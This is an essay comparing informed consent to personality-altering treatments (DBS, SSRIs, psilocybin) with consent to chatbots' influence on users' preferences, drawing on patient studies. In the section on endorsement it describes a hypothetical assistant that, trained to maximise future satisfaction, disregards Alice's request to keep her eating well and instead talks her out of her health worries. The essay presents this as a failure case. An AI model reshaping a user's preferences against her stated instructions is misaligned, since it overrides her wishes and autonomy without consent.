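# Prior consent to personality-altering medical treatments as a model for AI influence

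## What would it mean to consent to being changed by an AI system?

Some medical treatments can change a patient's desires, beliefs or personality, and doctors ask for the patient's consent before giving them. AI systems such as chatbots can also change what their users want and believe, but usually nobody asks the users for consent. Doctors have had decades to work out how much a patient's consent justifies, so medicine is a natural place to look for a model.

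Two invented cases show what consent to an AI system's influence would have to borrow from medical consent. In the first, a neurologist offers a sixty-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease surgery to place electrodes in her brain and ease her tremor. He explains the surgery, the risk of bleeding and infection, and the possibility that her personality will change somewhat, perhaps making her more impulsive or less attached to things she cares about now. She talks it over with her husband, comes back with questions and signs a form. In the second, a man of the same age starts using a chatbot to draft letters during his divorce. After eight months he talks to it most evenings about his daughter, politics and whether to go on working, and his views on all three have changed. When he started, he agreed to a page of terms that covered data, payment and permitted use but not how he might change.

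Both of them may be pleased with how they have turned out, but somebody told the woman beforehand that she might change, and she could have refused.

### Preference change and AI influence

Preference change is a change in what a person wants, values or enjoys, rather than in the options open to them. The man's preferences change if he stops enjoying films, but not if he just starts watching them at home because his local cinema has closed. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a liking or disliking for something. This broad definition is useful here because a drug or a chatbot may affect moods and habits that don't involve deliberate choice.

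AI influence is a difference in a person's preferences, beliefs or character that would not have arisen without the AI system. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the same idea in mathematical form. They write θ for a person's cognitive state, meaning everything that affects how the person evaluates things, and follow it through time as a trajectory θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. A policy π is the rule by which the system acts, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. The system influences the person if

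P(trajectory of θ | π) ≠ P(trajectory of θ | π_noop)

or in words, if the person's likely course of development differs from the one they would have had with the system inactive. Nothing in this is pejorative. A good tutoring program influences its pupils. So does a chatbot that keeps someone exactly as they were, if they would otherwise have changed their mind.

Influence is hard to measure because nobody can observe the baseline, which here is the eight months the man would have spent without the chatbot. "No AI" may not always be the right comparison anyway. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, suggest that the standard for an educational system might be a human tutor. A program that changed a pupil just as a good teacher would have done would then count as having no influence at all, which is sensible for setting limits but rather odd as a description. Still, *Brief chatbot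 interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports experimental evidence of the effect named in its title.

### The elements of informed consent

A person gives informed consent when they have the capacity to decide, have been told what matters to the decision, understand it, and voluntarily authorise what is proposed. Ethicists divide consent into slightly different elements. The encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent* reproduces a list of seven from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who include the doctor's recommendation and separate the patient's decision in favour of a plan from the authorisation of it. Five elements matter most: capacity, voluntariness, disclosure, understanding and authorisation.

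Disclosure requires the neurologist to tell the woman what the operation involves, what it may do to her and what else she could try. Understanding requires her to grasp this information, which people often do only partly. Participants in drug trials, for example, commonly overestimate how much the trial will benefit them, even after a careful explanation. Capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and to communicate a decision. Voluntariness requires that nobody is coercing her. Philosophers usually take coercion to mean threatening to make someone seriously worse off unless they agree.

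Authorisation is the act of giving permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that a person consents to another's doing something to them *under a certain description*. A patient who agrees to "an operation for tremor" has not obviously agreed to "an operation that may make me reckless", even if the two are the same operation. The man's click on the terms of service raises the same problem, because he agreed to something described to him as data handling. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) points out that people who consent to the use of their data for training AI are in effect authorising systems that may later shape their choices, in ways they cannot fully appreciate when they agree.

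The doctrine of informed consent has roots in research ethics and medical law. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, begins, "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." In ordinary treatment, doctors customarily withheld information, and the Hippocratic writings advised them to conceal most things from the patient. That custom declined during the twentieth century, and patients can now sue for negligence or battery when a doctor treats them without informed consent.

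The law has used three standards for how much a doctor must disclose, and they can give different results when a treatment might change a patient's personality. Under the professional standard, a neurologist must disclose what neurologists usually disclose, so he need not discuss character if his profession usually doesn't. Courts in the United States, England and Wales have largely moved away from this standard. The reasonable person standard covers whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant, and most people would presumably want to know that they might become different to live with. The individual standard covers what this particular patient would find relevant, given her own idea of a good life. If that idea centers on patience and self-control, a small risk of impulsiveness may matter more to her than the risk of infection.

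Research ethics already covers conversations with chatbots when the person talking is a research participant. A university review board approved the study in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) in advance. To reduce the risk of lasting changes in belief, the researchers chose debatable topics over polarising ones and ended each conversation automatically after five minutes. Afterwards they told participants that the chatbot had followed instructions to support a particular standpoint and let them withdraw their data, whereas the man has had no debriefing after eight months.

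Consent to AI influence also raises a worry about voluntariness that doctors meet less often. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), on the ethics of social robots, describes hidden influence, where people attribute their behaviour to their own motives when a technology has prompted it. If such influence produced the decision to consent, being well informed does not make that decision voluntary. This worry is strongest when a system obtains permission in the middle of a long relationship with its user, and much weaker when the user consents before the first conversation, which is one reason to take *prior* consent seriously.

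### Prior, retrospective and hypothetical endorsement

Consent is an act that can occur with or without endorsement, which is an attitude of approval toward a change in oneself. The woman may authorise the operation while hoping very much that her character stays as it is. She has then accepted the risk of a change without endorsing the change.

Carroll and colleagues also give an example that separates the kinds of endorsement. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant has learned in training to maximise her future satisfaction, and it can do this better by soothing her worries about her health than by constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt, and is truly satisfied.

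Prior endorsement is approval given before the change happens. Alice did not give it. She had asked for the opposite, and might well have been horrified by the outcome. If she had said at the start, "I'd be glad if I came to worry less about food," she would have endorsed at least part of the change in advance.

Retrospective endorsement is approval given afterwards, and Alice's assistant has it because she is content with the result. Much AI practice also relies on judgments made afterwards. Developers commonly train language models by having people compare finished answers and pushing the model towards the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues liken this to scoring a whole course of events by the person's final state of mind. Kanwal and Tran explicitly require later approval, which they call reflective endorsement. The person's dissatisfaction with everything that happened, judged by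 the preferences they hold at the end, must stay below a set tolerance. Alice's assistant would pass this test, which helps show why Kanwal and Tran also set separate limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences.

Hypothetical endorsement is what someone would have approved if asked. Nobody asked Alice whether she would accept an assistant that talked her out of her worries, provided it left her happier. A well-informed Alice might have agreed if her worries were exaggerated, but almost certainly not if her doctor shared them. The answer also depends on how much the imagined Alice knows and how the question is worded. Doctors reason similarly when an unconscious patient needs emergency care and nobody can find out her wishes. They presume that she would have consented if she could. Some ethicists object that this is a fiction and should not be called consent. Still,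 the doctors had no way to ask their patient. A developer who could have asked Alice has a much weaker excuse for appealing to what she would have said.

Earlier Alice and later Alice disagree, and sorting endorsement into kinds does not settle which of them should prevail.

### Three treatments that can change a person

How far prior consent can justify a change depends partly on how quickly the change happens and whether the person can reverse it. Three treatments differ widely in both speed and reversibility.

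In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a surgeon places thin electrodes deep in the brain and connects them, by wires under the skin, to a battery-powered pulse generator, usually in the chest. Most patients have Parkinson's disease or another movement disorder. Some have severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, and researchers have tried DBS for depression. Tremor can ease within seconds of switching on the current, while effects on mood or obsessions may take weeks or months. Clinicians can adjust the current or turn it off, but symptoms usually return when it is off.

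Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), such as fluoxetine and sertraline, are the most common class of antidepressant. Patients take them daily for depression, anxiety disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder, often on a family doctor's prescription. SSRIs act on serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, within hours, but mood generally takes two to six weeks to improve. Patients can stop taking them, preferably by reducing the dose gradually to limit withdrawal symptoms. Most effects then fade, though some people report sexual problems that persist.

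In psychedelic-assisted therapy, the patient takes a drug such as psilocybin, the active compound in "magic mushrooms", under supervision, with preparation before the session and support after it. The acute experience lasts around six hours, and the drug leaves the body within about a day. Most patients so far have been trial participants with depression, and earlier drugs had failed to help many of them. *COMP360 Psilocybin NDA Submitted to FDA for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (Derman, 2026) reports that the company Compass Pathways completed its application for US approval on 9 November 2026, based on three trials in more than 1,000 people. In one of these trials, 39% of those given two 25 mg doses had improved by at least a quarter on a standard depression scale by week six, and the response held to week 26, according to *New 6-Month Data From Second Phase 3 Trial Confirms Rapid Effect*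 (Kuntz, 2026).

| Treatment | Effects begin | Course of treatment | Going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | Seconds to hours for tremor; weeks or months for mood | Years, with adjustable current | Clinicians can switch off the current, but not undo the surgery |
| SSRI | Usually two to six weeks | Daily, for months or years | Patient tapers off; most effects fade |
| Psilocybin with therapy | Within about an hour; mood may lift within days | One or two drug sessions | Nothing to switch off once the session is over |

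Months of talking with a chatbot don't fit neatly into any of these rows. The man can stop more easily than a patient on SSRIs can, but stopping would not restore his old opinions about politics or work. In that respect he is closer to the psilocybin patient, although he has not had that patient's preparation.

### Preference-change preferences

Research on AI has no established counterpart to the neurologist's conversation with his patient. The nearest idea is what Franklin and colleagues call *preference-change preferences*, people's wishes about how their own preferences may be altered. They distinguish these from meta-preferences, which concern what one's preferences are or should become. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) give an example of a meta-preference: one of them dislikes mushrooms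 but would like to like them. Someone in that position could be glad to acquire the taste through a cookery course and still object to acquiring the same taste through subliminal advertising.

Franklin and colleagues argue from autonomy that some ways of changing a person's preferences are suspect. When a process works below awareness, the person cannot correctly understand where the resulting preferences came from. On this view, manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, while learning and deliberate work on one's own character are fine. Some people hold similar views about AI. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that actively advances a position and tries to influence its users, some because they wanted the decision left to the human and others because they feared bias. The remaining respondents may not have raised the matter.

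Such a preference is not yet consent, because it is a standing attitude that doesn't authorise anyone to do anything in particular. Ashton and Franklin therefore propose "preference-change consent". If a recommender system (software that selects videos, songs or products for a user) could predict how an item would change someone's preferences, it could ask before showing it, much as film classification warns viewers before they watch. Making that prediction would be difficult, since the system would need something like the trial evidence behind the neurologist's warnings. They also concede that asking might not end manipulation. A system could first influence what the user wants to want, and the user might then sincerely agree to the change.

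### Necessary, sufficient or merely useful?

Is prior consent necessary to make AI influence acceptable, is it sufficient, or is it merely useful?

If prior consent is necessary, the man's new opinions are the result of a wrong even if he reached them by good arguments and is happy with them. That seems too strong for much of what happens in conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real use of language models, does not count a change as distorted when the user has reflected on the AI's perspective, integrated it thoughtfully and feels that the new view represents their own values. Its test does not include prior permission. Requiring permission for every shift could also block changes that people have good reason to undergo, and *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* treats preventing legitimate change as a failure alongside causing illegitimate change. Medicine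 does not require a full consent process for everything either. A nurse taking blood needs little more than an outstretched arm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case for a demanding process is stronger when an intervention is riskier, has weightier effects or is more bound up with contested values, and when the practitioner has greater conflicts of interest or less supervision. The case is therefore much stronger for eight months of nightly advice from a company that profits when the user returns than for a spelling correction.

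Prior consent does not seem sufficient to justify whatever influence follows. Bioethicists usually object to blanket permission for doctors to do whatever they think best, and participants in a clinical trial keep the right to leave however firmly they promised to stay. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) considers other factors that bear on whether influence is acceptable: whether it causes harm, how visible it is to the person, what the influencer intends and who gains. For example, if a user agreed to "personalised encouragement" from a fitness assistant and then found it exploiting worries about his body to keep him exercising, it would be strange to treat his agreement as settling whether that was acceptable.

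Asking first may still serve a more modest purpose by warning people, giving them a chance to refuse, and leaving a record of what they most wanted to keep. Whether the change is acceptable would also depend on other things.

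## What do patients report after deep brain stimulation?

In 2006 Yves Agid, Michael Schüpbach and their colleagues published interviews with people who had received deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. The operations had greatly improved the patients' movement, but some were unhappy with much else in their lives. According to *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020), some said "I do not feel like myself anymore" or that they no longer recognised themselves.

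Patients' marriages and jobs often suffered too. Thomson (2020) reports in *“He’s Back so I’m Not Alone”* that 65% of Agid's patients with partners went through a marital crisis within two years of surgery. *Subthalamic Stimulation Improves Short-Term Satisfaction with Life and Treatment in Parkinson’s Disease* reports that Schüpbach's patients had more difficulty with their spouses, families and work, and that his team suspected the cause was the sudden and profound change in the patients' circumstances.

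Ethicists took these interviews as a warning that DBS might change who people are. Agid's team instead wrote that the trouble came "not directly from a modification of the patients’ personality" but from the difficulty of fitting back into family and work (quoted in Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024, *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*). For example, a woman who has cut up her husband's food for ten years may not know what to do when he suddenly wants to go dancing. Doctors who treat epilepsy with surgery call this sort of problem the burden of normality.

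### More oneself, or someone else

Psychiatric patients are a harder case, because they want the treatment to change how they think and feel. For *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed 18 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), between six months and seven and a half years after surgery. They asked each patient whether they had changed as a person, and deliberately left "person" undefined.

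Of the 18 patients interviewed, 13 felt they had become more themselves, four felt unchanged and one felt less herself. Some answered "yes, totally" and others "no, not at all" when they meant the same thing, that they were now who they would have been without the illness. The only patient who noticed no change at all had also benefited least from the treatment. The woman who felt less herself had become short-tempered and could no longer do several things at once, and a therapist who had known her since she was 15 agreed that this was not like her. The researchers chose interviewees for variety, so 13 out of 18 is not a success rate.

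A patient referred to as Adrian had lived with OCD since he was 13. Within minutes of the stimulation starting, someone in the room told him he had completely changed, and he agreed. He lost about 95% of his compulsions. He became open and spontaneous, went to birthday parties with his wife, and stopped listening to the Rolling Stones because "somehow I arrived at Johnny Cash". He thought this was the natural Adrian, and noticed himself doing things his father used to do. His wife was glad he suffered less, but she felt, "This is not the man I married." He talked to strangers in shops, missed signs that people were annoyed with him, and told friends about DBS research without asking about their lives. The clinicians tried other settings, but the compulsions immediately returned.

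Another patient, Janet, lost most of her OCD symptoms, but she also lost some friends. She spoke her mind more, cared less about other people, and could no longer concentrate on a magazine or paint as she used to. She disliked much of this but thought it was probably who she really was, and that OCD had made her adapt too much to others. Her case shows that patients can dislike a change and still see it as part of who they are. They can also enjoy a change that feels foreign, so approval and authenticity need separate questions.

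Most patients who had thought about what was part of who they were compared themselves with how they were before the illness, which is difficult for anyone who fell ill as a child. Others relied on what family and friends recognised. One woman went by whether she felt good about the new behaviour. That test looks weak because the treatment may itself affect how a person feels.

De Haan and colleagues conclude that their patients mostly changed in how they acted and dealt with people, while their convictions and interests stayed the same. Even Adrian had always liked music. This is reassuring up to a point, but Janet's loss of interest in other people is a preference change, and so is a new taste in music, though a harmless one. Other reports go further. In *The Lived Experiences of Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (Shahmoon, Smith and Jahanshahi, 2019), ten men interviewed after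 surgery described, among much else, a new appraisal of their values. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues, 2025) mentions a woman with severe Tourette's syndrome who preferred her more "normal" self after DBS, while her family worried that her political and religious views had shifted. Single cases like hers cannot show how often beliefs change, or why.

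All these patients gave their accounts in retrospect. For *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2023) interviewed six severely depressed patients and five caregivers before surgery, and again nine to eleven months after stimulation began. One patient found the second interview too much. Before the operation, most of them worried far more about whether it would work than about personality. Some caregivers said they would accept losing qualities they loved in the patient if the depression lifted. One man wondered whether he might become "like Jekyll and Hyde", with different values, and decided that he and his family would just have to cope.

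Afterwards that man said he was back to the person he had been twenty years earlier. His caregiver broadly agreed, though she found him "just a little bit more self-centred". People with smaller or briefer benefits noticed flashes of their old selves. Three patients had become irritable or angry, which they and their caregivers attributed to the strain of social life, disappointment with the results or a particular setting of the device. Stimulation caused manic episodes in one patient, who did things during them that she thought were out of character. Recovery also complicated some relationships, including that of a husband who had run everything for ten years and now had to stop.

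### Naming in advance what one fears losing

These interviews give detail but cannot show how common a change is. Merner and colleagues tried to measure this, using a standard that each patient set before surgery. They approached 58 consecutive Parkinson's patients whom the Cleveland Clinic had approved for DBS, and 52 joined, each with a care partner, usually a spouse.

Before the operation, each patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. The most common answers were traits the researchers call positive emotionality, such as humour, optimism and friendliness. Others named kindness, a quick mind, independence or faith in God. The patient and the care partner then separately marked on a line how strongly the patient currently showed each characteristic. They did the same six and twelve months after surgery, using the patient's original description. They also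 rated how much the patient as a whole had stayed the same since the first symptom of the disease.

Forty-nine pairs completed all three rounds. On average, the valued characteristics became stronger, according to both patients and care partners. The researchers counted a change in an individual patient as meaningful if a rating moved by at least one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) between the start and month six. By the patients' own ratings, 27 of the 49 changed meaningfully on at least one characteristic, with 23 gaining and four losing. The losses were in thinking, physical ability, self-regulation and what the researchers call character virtues. Care partners' ratings showed gains in 21 patients and losses in four.

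The gains did not correlate with improvements in movement. That counts against the idea that patients rated everything higher just because they could walk better, although a study of 49 patients could easily miss a modest correlation. Patients who have had brain surgery also have a motive to think well of the outcome. Merner and colleagues consider this unlikely to matter much after six or twelve months, but it is not obvious why the motive would fade by then.

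Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, reported much gloomier results. They asked 32 Parkinson's patients and their close relatives to judge in retrospect whether each of 44 standard descriptions fit the patient more, less or equally well since treatment. Only 17 of the patients had DBS, while the other 15 had pumps that deliver the drug levodopa into the intestine. Among the DBS patients, 12 said they had become less extraverted, 11 less conscientious and 11 more neurotic, meaning more anxious and emotionally unstable. Fourteen of their relatives also said the patient had become more neurotic.

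The two groups of researchers worked so differently that both results could be accurate.

| | Merner and colleagues | Scharfenort and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 49 with DBS, from a consecutive series at one clinic | 17 with DBS and 15 with pumps, mostly from a postal survey |
| Time of rating | Before surgery, then at 6 and 12 months | Once, looking back, typically 4 years after DBS |
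| Traits | Three that each patient feared losing | Five broad traits, from 44 fixed descriptions |
| What counts as a change | At least one standard deviation | Any net movement up or down |

The last row explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. Scharfenort and colleagues scored each answer −1, 0 or +1 and averaged the answers for each trait. Someone who marked seven of the eight extraversion descriptions as unchanged and one as weaker would score −1/8 and count as less extraverted. Merner and colleagues would probably have ignored such a small shift.

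What patients report may also depend on when they are asked. After four years, a person with a progressive brain disease has to remember what they were like before treatment and separate the treatment's effects from those of everything else that has happened. Benefits can also wear off. Kaiser, Kryspin-Exner and colleagues (2008), in *Long-term effects of STN DBS on mood*, followed 33 Parkinson's patients and found that mood and social functioning had improved at one year but returned to their starting level by three years, although movement was still better. Merner and colleagues stopped at one year, when patients' answers may have been more favorable than they would have been later.

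Scharfenort and colleagues sent their first questionnaire to 67 patients and got only 24 usable pairs, to which they added eight from a later study. Seven of the 17 DBS patients thought their movement had got worse since treatment, so DBS had not gone especially well in this group. The pump patients, who had no electrodes in their brains, reported some of the same unwelcome changes, including ten of the 15 who said they had become less conscientious. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two treatments, so the groups are not strictly comparable, but the overlap suggests that the disease or the passage of time accounts for part of the change.

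Merner and colleagues' design is the better guide to what a candidate should expect in the first year. Its main weakness is that it can miss the loss of a trait nobody thought to worry about. A patient might keep her humour, kindness and faith but take up gambling, and her ratings for those three traits would barely change. The rating of the whole person should reflect some of this, but only if the patient or her partner sees the gambling as a change in her. The method is very good at keeping the standard fixed. If the woman in the opening example had named patience before her operation, nobody could later judge the result by cheerfulness instead.

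### What relatives notice

A patient might also fail to notice a change. De Haan and colleagues describe a study of 40 Parkinson's patients three months after surgery in which relatives found them less thoughtful, more impulsive and more likely to act without regard to the consequences. The patients did not report these changes. If stimulation makes people more impulsive and less reflective, it may also weaken their ability to notice the change, much as a drunk person is a poor judge of how drunk they are. Sremic, Krsek and Baticic (2025), in *Deep Brain Stimulation*, observe that impulsiveness and altered self-esteem are often more obvious to caregivers than to patients.

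Such blindness can be temporary. One man in Thomson's Parkinson's interviews talked without stopping and rang people to say he would pick them up in ten minutes. His wife was frightened, but he felt wonderful. When the neurologist changed the settings, the behaviour disappeared, and he found the change terrible, rather like coming off a drug. Another patient had urged the family to buy heaters they did not need, and later laughed at the idea. Clinicians can usually find settings that control symptoms without such elation, though a Dutch patient had to choose between mania and immobility.

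Patients and relatives do not always disagree. In the Cleveland study, their ratings tended to rise and fall together. Scharfenort and colleagues found the sharpest disagreement over agreeableness. Eight of the 17 DBS patients thought they had become more agreeable, while seven of the relatives thought the patient had become less so. Relatives have to live with the result, which is a reason both to trust their judgment and to be cautious about it. A spouse may mind a patient's new assertiveness because it is inconvenient. Adrian's wife also could not compare him with how he was without OCD, because he already had it when they married.

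Informant reports are therefore most useful for behaviour that the patient may not see, and less useful for deciding which version of the patient is the real one. In one of the families Thomson interviewed, a patient told the neurologist, "I'm fine. I'm fine." His partner said, "well, actually", and described his impulsive behaviour. Adjusting the device soon stopped the behaviour.

### Does stimulation cause the changes?

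The philosopher Frederic Gilbert and his colleagues argued in 2018 that ethicists had built a large debate on very little evidence. *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) summarises their argument. Only 12.5% of the first-hand studies that Gilbert's team reviewed gave significant evidence of a link between DBS and changes in personality, identity, autonomy or related aspects of the self. Eight studies had investigated the link directly, and none had a control group. The changes may have occurred because patients had trouble adjusting to better health, or because relief from tremor exposed psychiatric symptoms that were already there.

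Personality changes in Parkinson's patients after DBS may have causes other than the stimulation. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, point out that the disease itself is associated with caution, low interest in novelty, depression and apathy. The drugs for it can instead lead to gambling, overspending and compulsive sex. Doctors usually lower the dose after successful surgery, and apathy may follow. If a patient seems flat a year after DBS, the cause may therefore be the stimulation, the smaller dose or another year of illness. Causes are also hard to separate in de Haan and colleagues' interviews with OCD patients, who received cognitive behavioural therapy along with the stimulation.

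Hope and attention may also contribute. De Haan and colleagues describe a trial of DBS for depression in which 3 of 15 patients with the current on had responded after 16 weeks, compared with 2 of 14 with it off. Another trial did find a difference between having the current on and off.

Wilt and colleagues reviewed the Parkinson's research and found very little evidence that broad traits such as extraversion change after DBS. They found somewhat more consistent evidence that patients became better able to pursue work, leisure and social life. Only one randomised trial they found had measured personality, and most studies were too small to detect any but strong effects. The evidence therefore supports telling candidates that a transformation is unlikely, but not assuring them that their personality won't change.

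Stimulation could plausibly affect personality directly, because the brain circuits for movement run alongside others involved in emotion and self-restraint, and current can spread between them. Difficulty adjusting to good health does not easily explain why the man who had been ringing people up stopped when his neurologist changed the settings. Using a simpler form of this reasoning, one of Thomson's patients blamed DBS for his temper because it had appeared suddenly, whereas his Parkinson's had always progressed gradually.

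Pugh and colleagues doubt that a better trial could show, for many patients, whether stimulation changes character directly or through recovery. Researchers could compare the same people with the current on and off. If the current changes someone's character without helping the tremor, and the change disappears when the current is off, stimulation looks like the direct cause. If the tremor improves and character stays the same, recovery does not by itself change character. But tremor relief and character change often come and go together, and then the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. Researchers would need a second group who had recovered just as much without stimulation, and hardly any such people exist because DBS is typically a last resort.

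Pugh and colleagues also think the cause matters less than Gilbert's team suppose. They accept that the changes are relatively rare, but argue that a patient who experiences one has a problem whatever the cause. For consent, this seems right. The woman deciding about surgery wants to know how likely she is to end up different. If her marriage ended, it would be little help to have been told that surgery would change her only indirectly, by making her well. The cause matters more afterwards, when deciding how to respond. If the current is causing the change, a clinician may be able to stop it with a new setting, and it would be harmful to urge the patient to accept it as part of a new life instead.

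Candidates also need to compare the changes DBS might cause with those the disease will go on causing without surgery. In Thomson's interviews, patients and caregivers described the changes from Parkinson's and its drugs as larger, more pervasive and more distressing than those after DBS. Several patients wanted the operation partly because they hoped to get an earlier self back.

### What candidates hear before surgery

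Thomson interviewed 11 Parkinson's patients and 11 caregivers in the last few weeks before surgery, and many did not know that DBS might affect personality, mood or behaviour. Those who did know had more often learned it from websites, journal articles or other patients than from the medical team. A few had heard that Parkinson's drugs could lead to gambling and assumed that the warning applied only to the drugs. One neurologist was much blunter, telling his patient, "you won't be the same person".

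Most of the patients had passed psychiatric and cognitive assessments meant to protect them, but some became overconfident and took their good results to mean that their personality was unlikely to change. Others thought their stable temperament made change unlikely. Problems such as compulsive gambling are less likely in people with no psychiatric history, but they do occur.

Thomson allows that the doctors may have explained all this and the patients forgot. Shaw and colleagues report that patients in several studies remembered key consent information poorly after DBS. People facing brain surgery have a lot to absorb and tend to be preoccupied with bleeding, bandages and whether the surgery will work. Consent practice also varies a good deal between clinicians and hospitals, and Thomson found no clinical guidelines that specifically set out the consent process for DBS in Parkinson's disease.

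Talk of personality change may frighten people away from an effective treatment, which is one argument for saying little about it. Merner and colleagues worry that such talk also adds to the stigma of brain implants. In Thomson's interviews, the prospect of personality change worried some people but put nobody off. The interviewees already had a date for surgery, however, so this is weaker evidence about people at an earlier stage of deciding. Vague warnings seem more likely to frighten people than specific ones. A clinician can say that irritability, impatience and impulsiveness are possible, that changes caused by the current usually pass or respond to new settings, and that turning into a "monster", as one caregiver put it, is not a realistic worry. Pugh cites an argument by Robyn Bluhm and colleagues that extreme cases such as mania raise different concerns from the adjustments most patients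 face, which is a reason to explain the two separately.

Thomson suggests that clinicians also ask what patients and caregivers most value in the patient's personality. The list of three characteristics would work well for this, because the neurologist can discuss specific traits and everyone can check them later.

Caregivers need the same information, since they may be the first to see a problem. The wife of the man who talked without stopping had wondered why neurologists kept asking about gambling and drinking, and understood only when his behaviour changed. She did not know that a new stimulator setting could stop it. *Tackling psychosocial maladjustment in Parkinson's disease patients following subthalamic deep-brain stimulation* (Flores Alves Dos Santos, Tezenas du Montcel and colleagues, 2017) reports a French team's randomised trial of a fuller approach. Thomson describes seven sessions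 for patients and caregivers, some before surgery and some after, which separately address the operation, social life and the couple. Participants watch videos of possible outcomes, including one of a patient with apathy. The long-term results were encouraging, particularly for social adjustment, but the sample was small.

Consent to DBS continues after the operation. Pugh and colleagues note that patients must repeatedly decide whether and how to continue, and that they usually make these decisions while the stimulator is on. Follow-up appointments would be the natural time to ask about personality, but some of Thomson's participants said nobody had asked them about it. Medication and device settings took up most of the visit.

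### When the device comes out or support ends

Several of Thomson's participants took comfort in knowing that someone could always turn the device off. But patients who benefit from stimulation can lose that benefit when it stops. Adrian, for example, could regain his old manner only if his compulsions returned too. Turning the device off also leaves some of the consequences in place, because a marriage damaged by months of reckless behaviour does not recover when the behaviour stops.

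One of Thomson's patients had to have the device removed because of an infection. With the device, the patient said, "it was the old me rather than what we've got now", with more energy and no need to plan each day around the hours when the medication wore off. The distress came from losing a self that DBS had restored, not from any unwelcome change of personality. A consent discussion that covers only the risks of having the device would not prepare a patient for that loss.

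People with implants also depend on others for years. Before her operation, one patient in the depression trial asked, "who’s going to maintain me when these doctors retire?" Every patient in the trial had trouble recharging the battery, which for one took two or three hours every second night. Some did not trust themselves to change the settings. Doctors outside the specialist team often knew little about DBS for depression, and the manufacturer's representatives had to advise them on managing the device during unrelated procedures.

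Her question is more pressing for psychiatric patients, because most of them can get DBS only through trials, which eventually end. US regulators allow it outside research for only one psychiatric condition, OCD, under a humanitarian exemption. The clinical ethicist Lauren Sankary, whom Kusterbeck interviewed for a medical trade publication, says ethics boards should examine a trial's plans for device removal, continued access to devices and follow-up care after the study ends. She also wants patients to think beforehand about replacement batteries and who will decide for them if they lose capacity while the device is still running.

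## What do antidepressants show about gradual personality change?

Unlike a patient with a brain implant, who has a team of specialists and an adjustable device, a patient who starts an SSRI usually has a short appointment with a family doctor, a box of pills and a leaflet. The drug then works over weeks of ordinary life at home. If the patient's character changes, it does so slowly, and many other things could explain the change.

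These drugs are also very common. According to Medsafe, New Zealand's medicines regulator, about 10% of the country's population received an SSRI or a closely related drug in 2024 (*Update on sexual dysfunction (post SSRI sexual dysfunction, PSSD)*, 2026). *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment* (De las Cuevas, 2026) reports that antidepressant use in OECD countries rose by about half between 2011 and 2021. Many patients keep taking the pills long after their depression has lifted. Even a slight effect on character would therefore reach far more people than DBS does. Yet before treatment, doctors and patients mostly discuss mood and bodily side effects, and seldom discuss character.

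### Less depressed, or less neurotic?

People who take SSRIs for depression tend to become less neurotic and more extraverted on personality questionnaires. Researchers used to assume that this was a by-product of feeling better, since depressed people answer questionnaires more negatively. *Personality change during depression treatment* (Tang, DeRubeis and colleagues, 2009) tested that assumption.

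A trial randomly assigned 240 adults with moderate to severe depression to the SSRI paroxetine (120 people), a placebo (60) or cognitive therapy (60), and measured their depression and personality before and after eight weeks of treatment. Depression in the placebo group fell by 1.2 standard deviations, which was 75% of the improvement on the drug, according to Psychiatric News' *SSRIs Produce Positive Changes in Two Personality Traits*. But the placebo group's neuroticism fell by only 0.18 standard deviations, and their extraversion barely changed.

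Tang and colleagues then compared patients whose depression had improved equally. Those on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism as those on placebo, and 3.5 times as much in extraversion. If lower neuroticism scores merely reflected recovery from depression, the two groups should have reported about the same change.

After the eight weeks, placebo patients could switch to paroxetine. The personalities of those who switched then changed much more than they had on placebo, according to the US National Institute of Mental Health's summary, *Effects on Personality May Be Mechanism of Antidepressant Effectiveness*. This is weaker evidence, because these patients presumably knew they were now taking the real drug. The matching also has a weakness, because although randomisation makes the whole groups comparable, people who improve a lot on placebo may differ from people who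 improve equally on paroxetine.

When Tang and colleagues controlled for the change in either trait, paroxetine no longer had a significant advantage over placebo in relieving depression. Among patients who responded to the drug, those whose neuroticism had fallen further were also less likely to relapse. The drug may relieve depression partly by changing personality, or it may act on something that underlies both. In the first case, a doctor could not sensibly list personality change as a side effect, and a patient could not consent to the relief while declining the change.

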